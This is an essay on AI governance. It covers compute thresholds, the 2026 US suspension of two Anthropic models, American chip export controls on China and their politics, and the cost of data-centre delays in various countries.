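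Such customer checks resemble the ones banks run on account holders. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many they use and for how long. It could keep records for the government, confirm a developer's account of its training run, or cut off a customer who breaks the law. But it may not know what the customer is training, and a customer can split work between several companies. Closer monitoring would reveal more, but it would also expose business secrets and personal data, two of the risks Sastry and colleagues list.

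Governments can also influence AI development by providing public compute. A government that pays for chips can decide which projects get them, and can favour research on safety or medicine that companies neglect. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Public compute needs no new legal powers because it works by offering developers a resource, but it has no effect on those that already have enough chips.

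Tests before release come closest to controlling the model itself. Testers ask the model to carry out a cyberattack, for example, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it. The testers need access to the model, which a government can get by law, by agreement or by pressure. The United States tried agreement and pressure, but not law, in the summer of 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

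In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber skills. The order sets no compute threshold.

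The order called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. It expressly created no mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a site on law and national security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such licensing lawfully.

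A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used them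 before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official told Politico the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours".

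Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. In one case, Fable 5 had produced code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but others could run the same test on the models it named, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported its view in an open letter. The order gave no details of the threat.

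Anthropic and the government settled the matter in under three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. It also promised to expand designated officials' early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and set aside a share of its compute for government testing and research.

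OpenAI also changed its plans. At the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these partners as vetted. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these events made the framework voluntary "in name only". The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and distrusts this administration, but the sequence of events supports its case. After seeing a rival lose its two best models overnight, a company could hardly treat the next request as optional. However, the resulting system lacked most of what makes licensing predictable, such as public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Rozenshtein reports that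 the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) asked in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to any coalition of democracies because a ban on sharing would end work like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

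### Whether the power lay over compute or models

Commerce used its power over models, sending a letter that required a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did not restrict Anthropic's chips, and the company kept running its other models as before.

Commerce also had to stretch export law to do this. When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the weights (the model's trained parameters) stay on the provider's servers, and only access to a capability crosses the border, as an analysis in Tech Policy Press observes. Harvard Law Review doubts that this counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as one, but users see only the model's replies, never the weights or the source code. Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

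The government could respond that a rival can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so giving access is much like handing over the model. *Harvard Law Review* counters that engineers can likewise reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules for foreigners in the United States exempt finished programs. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some of a model's outputs might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain the information needed to build a cyberattack tool. That could justify blocking those outputs, but to justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

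Compute did matter in one way. Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours because customers used them through servers and had no copies of their own. This helped only because the company was willing to obey the order. It obeyed because it is American, and the order would have bound it just as much if its servers had been in Finland.

The episode supports the second premise for the United States, though for a different reason than its advocates usually give. American officials could control the model because its developer was under American law. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow for this, writing that countries with leading developers have "the first claim on setting the rules". They add that countries hosting the compute will have a substantial say over safety tests, values and permitted uses. But when customers around the world lost Fable 5 in June 2026, their governments had no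 part in the decision, even if they hosted data centres.

### Where control over compute runs out

Better methods gradually weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of China's lag, that they halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. After about 23 months, a model as capable as the one in the example would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is below even the European threshold. Developers also keep using more compute. If a developer's training runs grow at the usual four- to fivefold a year, a successor to the same model would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ within about three months. So a fixed threshold covers more and more new models, even as it becomes possible to train models below it that have the abilities that worried legislators.

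Legislators can correct for part of this. The European Commission can change its threshold and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. California requires a yearly review of its definitions. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by testing cyber skills directly. But a test needs a finished or nearly finished model, while a threshold can alert officials before training starts. It might be sensible to use compute to choose which models to test, then base decisions about those models on the results.

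Training compute thresholds can miss two kinds of AI even when officials keep the numbers up to date. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models, such as those for military use, can be dangerous with little compute. Thresholds can also miss models that use extra compute on hard problems after training, because neither the European nor the Californian total includes that compute.

Published weights are harder to control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so export controls work only at certain points. A letter like the one of 12 June would be useless against copies on thousands of strangers' machines. American export rules also exempt software that its developer has made widely available, so they may apply more easily to a company that guards its model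 than to one that gives it away. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models with new rules.

Control over compute could in principle help, because a large open-weight model still needs hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips. That is more than a laptop can hold, and a government could tell cloud companies not to run a dangerous model. But 35 chips are a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run needs, and a criminal group or a foreign ministry could buy them. Detectability, one of the properties that Sastry and colleagues list, is much weaker at this scale, and they recommend leaving small amounts of compute unregulated to protect privacy.

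On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different AI models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, since many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the figures show that users with a free choice often pick a model whose developer is outside American jurisdiction.

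A host country's influence over a foreign developer depends on how much the developer needs the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, and a forced shutdown would presumably cost at least as much.

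But an oil exporter mostly wants a better price. A host that wants a developer to change its model is asking for a change that affects every user, and the developer may prefer to move its work to another country. Carrying out the threat would also deter future investors. Several hosts could ask for more by acting together, because a developer could not escape their rules by moving between them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend common standards for transparency and incident reports, along with joint safety research.

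## Keeping advanced chips from rivals

The third premise, that policy can keep most compute in democracies, depends partly on stopping rivals from getting enough advanced chips. American export controls are the main way to do this, because American companies design most AI chips and the factories that make them rely on American tools.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It lists the goods that need a licence for export to certain countries and decides who gets one. Officials refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but under case-by-case review they may approve a sale that meets their conditions. BIS can therefore allow a chip to be sold in China without taking it off the list.

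BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The length matters because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does up to 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, which is above the limit of 4,800. The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, scores about 15,800. BIS also limits performance relative to a chip's size, so that sellers can't avoid the limit by dividing a powerful design into several small chips.

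Licence requirements also depend on the buyer. A company headquartered in China needs a licence for a controlled chip even if its data centre is in Malaysia. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence for most American goods.

These limits would achieve little if China could make equally good chips, so the United States also restricts chipmaking machines. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the first such controls on China to 2019. China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that this has left SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, stuck with a process that Nvidia last used for the A100. McGuire worked on the National Security Council under President Biden and supports the controls.

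AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2025. It would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a lack of memory. Even with two dies in each chip, more than half of the dies would go unused. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the memory limit probably affects running models more than training them.

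American export law also covers some goods made abroad. Suppose Huawei designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. Because TSMC's factories contain American machines, the "foreign direct product rule" requires TSMC to get an American licence to deliver the chip, even though it never enters the United States. TSMC has good reason to comply, since it would struggle to run its factories without American suppliers. But the rule has not always worked. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

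### From the 2022 ban to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as the A100. The ban covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. Heim told ChinaTalk that these were just as effective as the banned chips and that a year was lost to the oversight. BIS fixed the rule in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed test. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the controls tightened, and may also have got some H800s.

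In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Framework was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through other countries. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced a cap on how much compute they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

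In April 2025 President Trump's administration banned sales to China of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, but it reversed the ban that summer. In December it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The lawyer Dilyn Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that the US government would get a 25 percent cut.

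The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, and it may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has sold to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

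The easier terms apply only to data centres in China. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a site in Malaysia, BIS still presumes it will deny the licence. This fits one of McGuire's worries about the sales, that Chinese cloud companies could use American chips to compete with American cloud companies around the world.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to McGuire, the administration also feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. McGuire thought the sales were a mistake. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own industry could produce in a year until at least 2028. However, he wrote before BIS published the volume limit, which allows Nvidia to sell China three million H200s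 only after selling six million in the United States. Six million is more than all the AI chips Nvidia made in 2025.

The Chinese government did more than the US government to limit H200 sales to China. In January, David Sacks, then still at the White House, said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Five months later, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported that US regulators had approved sales to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities had not let AI companies buy the chips.

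### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also get American chips without a licence. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server company, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the servers would hold about 60,000 chips, enough to fill a large data centre.

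The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, has had more political effect. A federal indictment alleges that the company helped divert American AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of spying for China, which Beijing denies. In the autumn of 2026, the press reported a past relationship between her and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He stepped down, and the board later rehired him. In early December he told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information with her. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties asked whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

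Renting chips abroad has mostly been legal, so a Chinese company that can't buy a chip for use in Shanghai can rent one in Southeast Asia from an owner who bought it lawfully. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would control such rentals, but by May the Senate had not passed it.

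There are arguments for leaving rentals alone. The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer's access, whereas the US government cannot switch off a smuggled chip. American companies also earn money from rentals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the export controls, adds that no government would let its armed forces or police put sensitive data on foreign servers. That is a fair point about running military AI abroad, but it applies less to training, because a company can train a model in Malaysia, copy the file to China and run it there on Huawei's chips. If the controls are meant to keep China's best models behind, rentals can undermine them as much as smuggling does.

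### The three Acts in the defence bill

Three bills to tighten the controls had been in Congress for months before the Megaspeed scandal. In July 2026 senators added them to their version of the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so measures that might fail alone are more likely to become law as part of it.

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. It would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. An earlier version set the ban at two years, according to a news item on the website of one of its sponsors, Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).
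- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their advanced chips are, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) adds that it also covers maintenance, which matters because China already owns many foreign machines that need servicing.

All three are in the final text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. McGuire said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several important machines that foreign companies may now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also require the Commerce Department to introduce licences for remote access, much as the House had wanted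 in January.

By 9 December neither chamber had voted on this text, though The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. The president would then have to sign it, and its effect would depend largely on how the Commerce Department wrote and enforced the new rules. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were already trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could stop them.

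### What the controls have achieved

Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from China's own AI companies. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives who want more chips have a reason to complain of a shortage, but their complaints probably reflect a real problem because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who say the controls are futile.

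Production figures support them. McGuire compares the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia by multiplying the number of chips each company will make by the chips' performance. He estimates that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Those estimates assume that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expect. With lower output, which McGuire thinks more likely, the figure falls to about 1 percent by 2027. Four million chips would be about 40 percent of Nvidia's number, but they would provide only 2 percent as much computing power because the average Nvidia chip would be about twenty times as powerful.

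Other estimates for 2026 are similar or lower. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites calculations by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's planned output of 750,000 of its newest chips at under 1 percent of its American competitors' computing capacity. These comparisons use Huawei to represent China and leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's output can also grow quickly while its share falls, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

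The quality of Huawei's newest chip is harder to judge. The Hudson Institute ranks the Ascend 950PR below the H100 of 2022, while Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and the H200. The comparison depends heavily on the numerical precision used in the test, since the Huawei chip supports 4-bit numbers and these older Nvidia chips don't. Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei plans to increase compute per chip, build much larger linked systems and improve its software over the next few years. Meanwhile, Nvidia says its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

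Memory may become less of an obstacle. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum says that China is only one generation behind, with the Chinese manufacturer CXMT shipping in 2026 the kind of memory that the South Korean market leader shipped in volume in 2024. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with forecasts that Huawei's share will keep shrinking, unless CXMT can make only small quantities.

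None of these figures show what China would have built without the controls. Before the controls began, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If Chinese companies had kept buying a fifth of its output, they would now own several times their current share of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 percent. But they might have bought less. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told ChinaTalk that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, though a shortage would normally raise prices. Most of China's large technology companies had also not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as American ones. Miller suggested that they doubted there was enough demand, or feared that a chatbot might say something embarrassing about Xi Jinping. McGuire attributes the low spending to the lack of chips to buy. Both explanations could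 be true, and the spending figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

Heim argued that export controls reduce the supply of chips over years and can't stop a developer that already has a stockpile. DeepSeek could train a system on 20,000 chips but wouldn't be able to train one that needed a million. On this view, the success of Chinese models in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence about whether the controls work. But the argument also makes the controls hard to test, because their supporters can always say the effect is still a few years away. By mid-2026 the ban was almost four years old, and the best Chinese models were still only about four to eight months behind.

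The earlier formula for China's lag gives a rough estimate of how much tighter controls could add to the American lead. Halving the compute available to Chinese developers adds one doubling time, or about five and a half months. If both sides keep finding better methods, the gain is closer to three months. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would give the United States about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. Rhodium Group expects an advantage of six or seven times in 2027 unless enforcement becomes much stricter. Increasing that advantage to eleven times would add roughly two and a half to four months to the lead.

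That is worth having if a few months matter, but it wouldn't be enough for the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. Added to a lead of four to eight months, it would bring the total to a year at best. A longer lead would have to come from limits on distillation or from AI research that speeds itself up. The controls have clearly kept a large amount of compute out of China, but it is much less clear that they can keep Chinese models far behind.

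### China's chip industry, allies and retaliation

The most common objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Bernstein, an investment research firm, forecasts that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to have about half of the country's high-end market in 2026, and Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year. Huawei can spend this money on better chips, and its customers will find and report bugs in its software. Brookings concludes that American companies will no longer dominate the Chinese market and warns against trying to keep China "in a technological box".

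Supporters reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls on AI chips. It had already launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund. Anthropic also notes that the Chinese cloud executive who wanted American chips dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing would support Huawei anyway, selling Nvidia's chips to China gives it more compute without removing Huawei as a future competitor.

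The objection is more convincing about chips than about chipmaking machines and memory. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on the machines limits how many it can supply. Selling H200s while restricting machines would make sense for someone who wanted to weaken Huawei and could accept more compute in China. Banning chips while leaving gaps in the machine controls would be the worst combination for the United States, because Huawei would have both the customers and the means to supply them. The MATCH Act may therefore matter more in the long run than the ban on Blackwell chips, although the chips get more attention.

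Beijing's refusal to allow H200 purchases doesn't fit either side's account very well. McGuire read an earlier refusal to import the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but China kept blocking purchases after Washington offered the much better H200. This suggests that the Chinese government puts its own chip industry ahead of its AI companies' demand for compute. It could do so partly because those companies could still rent American chips abroad. If they lost that access, blocking purchases would hurt them more.

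The controls also burden allies. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that the 2022 controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the competition between the United States and China. Both countries have companies that sell chipmaking machines, and the MATCH Act calls on them to do more. The same essay puts the cost of the disruption to semiconductor companies, including American ones, at hundreds of billions of dollars. That total depends on how much these companies would have sold to China without the controls, which is as uncertain as how much compute China would have built.

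CNAS supports controls on China but warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to develop alternatives to American technology. The Diffusion Framework offended countries it was not aimed at. A Polish minister who learned in January 2025 that Washington would ration his country's chips had good reason to look for other suppliers, even after Washington withdrew the rule four months later. CNAS recommends combining stronger enforcement against China with more generous supply to partners. This is probably the best available answer, but putting more chips in more countries creates more places from which to smuggle or rent them.

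China can also retaliate. By May 2025 it had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which foreign factories need to make electric cars and many other products. The Cairo Review expected the costs to rise as Western countries tried to build their own supply chains. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that when the three Acts were added to the Senate bill in July 2026, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains.

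On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft, described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

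These draft rules would hurt the United States much less than a shortage of rare earths. American developers don't depend on Chinese models, and the ones they do use are mostly open-weight or available online. The rules may matter more to other countries. A government that wanted a Chinese company to install its best model in a local data centre might need Beijing's approval, so it would depend on an export licence whether it chose the United States or China.

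Supporters of the American controls can answer that China restricted minerals because it had leverage, and that it would keep that leverage if Washington gave in. On this view, the United States should keep the controls and develop other sources of minerals. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and during that time each new American restriction risks another Chinese one. The controls also affect the chances of an agreement on AI safety, and that effect depends on how Beijing responds to pressure.

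### Whether a democracy can hold the policy steady

Export controls work slowly, so governments need to keep them up for years. The American record is mixed. Both Trump administrations and the Biden administration restricted chipmaking machines, and since October 2022 Washington has kept Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market. Policy on less advanced chips has changed a great deal. In 2022 Washington banned sales of the A100 to China when the chip was two years old, but in 2026 it offered to license the H200, which was then about the same age.

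Companies that lose sales have a reason to fight the rules. In 2025 Nvidia led lobbying, with White House support, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Technology companies also opposed the three Acts in 2026. The government now has a financial interest in exports too, since it takes a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales to China.

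Diplomacy also puts pressure on export controls. They were in dispute again when President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, and Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A president who can relax the controls by changing a licensing policy can offer to do so in a trade deal. That makes them a less dependable way to keep a lead, because their future depends on what else the president wants from Beijing.

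These reversals also give Chinese companies good reason to stockpile American chips now and prepare for a switch to Huawei, since a company that can buy this year may lose access next year. China then gets both American compute and a stronger chip industry of its own. Either steady policy would give China less, because a ban would withhold the compute and continued sales would weaken Huawei.

But democratic politics can also correct a weak policy. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, journalists reported on rented chips in Southeast Asia, and legislators publicly questioned the head of one of the world's most valuable companies. Legislators also returned with the three Acts, which are stronger than a similar measure Nvidia had defeated a year earlier. It took a scandal to speed the Acts up, though, and if stricter rules depend on scandals, they will not always come when they are needed.

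Putting the rules into law would make them harder for a president to trade away. It would also make them slower to change, which matters because chips improve every year and the 2022 rule needed correcting within a year. The AI Overwatch Act partly addresses this by making its ban temporary. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the ban's minimum term of 18 months will end in mid-2028, the year Anthropic hopes to see the American lead growing.

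## Building data centres in democracies

The third premise requires democracies to keep chips from China and also to build data centres with enough electricity to run their own chips. In many countries, building and powering these data centres takes years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive to developers, and concluded that speed matters more than cheap power or low taxes.

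### Carnegie's model of a data centre

The model estimates what a new 100-megawatt data centre would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. China is not included. A site of that size is large, but no longer big enough to train a frontier model.

The model includes the costs of chips and other equipment, construction, electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the owner can at first charge $10 an hour for Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and keeps its chips busy 70 percent of the time. They also assume that prices fall as better chips appear and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They value the business at the end of twelve years at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.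 They discount future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation, so $1.06 next year counts the same as $1 today. On these assumptions, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion.

They then changed one thing at a time to see how much value the American site would lose.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
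| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

A new site running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, so a loss of about $550 million for a whole year's delay may seem low. But the owner still gets twelve years of income, only a year later. At a 6 percent discount rate, waiting a year for something worth $10 billion costs

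$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $570 million

which is close to Carnegie's figure. Electricity matters less than many people expect because it takes less than 5 percent of an American site's revenue. Differences in wages and land prices matter little too, because most of the construction budget goes on chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated how long a typical project takes to go from approval to running its first chips. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The American figure is the average of 18 months for a site that starts with its own generators and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection.

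In the final ranking, the United Arab Emirates comes first and the United States second. If the American site is worth 100, the Emirati one is worth 103.5. A year's delay would lower the American figure to about 94.5, below Finland, Canada and India, and put the United States fifth. If American projects went nine months faster, the United States would come first.

### What the ranking depends on

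The discount rate largely determines how much a delay costs. At 4 percent instead of 6, a year's delay would cost a little under 4 percent of the site's value, and doubling electricity prices would probably reduce that value more. Companies that borrow to build usually face higher rates than cash-rich ones such as Google, so delays cost them more. The model also leaves out what an AI developer loses if a rival trains a better AI system during the delay. Carnegie's figure may therefore be too low for the largest developers.

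A bigger weakness is the assumption that a data centre earns the same in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent. By that ratio, a price difference of just over 3 percent matters as much as a year's delay. They found that what Google and Amazon charge for older Nvidia chips varies by no more than 10 percent across most of the countries, but is 23 percent higher in South Korea. Those are hourly rental prices, and a company that trains its own models gets the same model wherever it builds. Still, differences of this size could easily change the order in the middle of the ranking. The main results also leave out India's planned twenty-year tax holiday, which might lift India above the United States.

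The construction times are partly guesses, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues had 20 usable American projects but only a few good examples for some other countries. They describe their confidence outside the United States as moderate to low. The American figure assumes a state that welcomes data centres, such as Texas. The times also exclude early planning and land permits, because companies rarely publish when that work starts, so the model is poor evidence of how much time faster planning permission would save. One operator told the researchers that permits are a smaller obstacle than power, since specialist firms often get permits for several sites at once.

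The ranking is also of little use for assessing democracies as a group. If American projects slowed down and developers built in Finland, Canada or India instead, the share of compute in democracies (as Carnegie defines them) would stay the same. The model also calculates the value of one site at a time, so it doesn't show how many such sites a country could power. Finland, for example, may be an excellent place for the next data centre without having enough power for a hundred more.

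### Getting power sooner

Most delays come from the electricity grid. Connecting a new power source in the United States took five years on average in 2023, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which the grid needs to change voltage, now take more than two years to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend several ways to shorten these delays.

One option is a fast lane for permits and grid connections, open to developers that use clean power or pay for grid upgrades. If it saved a developer six months, worth an estimated $353 million, a government could ask for $200 million towards the local grid in return, and the developer would still gain $153 million. The payment would equal $10,000 per household in a county with 20,000 households.

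Grid operators can also clear speculative requests from their connection queues. Developers often apply for connections in several places and build in only one, so planners prepare for demand that never comes. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers withdraw two-thirds of requests when they have to pay. Texas connects new power plants before upgrading the lines around them, and cuts the plants' output when those lines are full. Connecting a plant this way takes two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. Britain introduced a similar scheme in 2010, but it compensates plants for switching off, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year.

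Data centres that can cut their demand at peak times make better use of the existing grid, because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. According to an International Energy Agency estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the United States and the EU could fit about 110 gigawatts of new data centres onto their current grids if the data centres reduced their demand 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. During those hours, operators could switch to batteries, postpone some work or move it to another region. The total doesn't show whether the spare power is where developers want to build.

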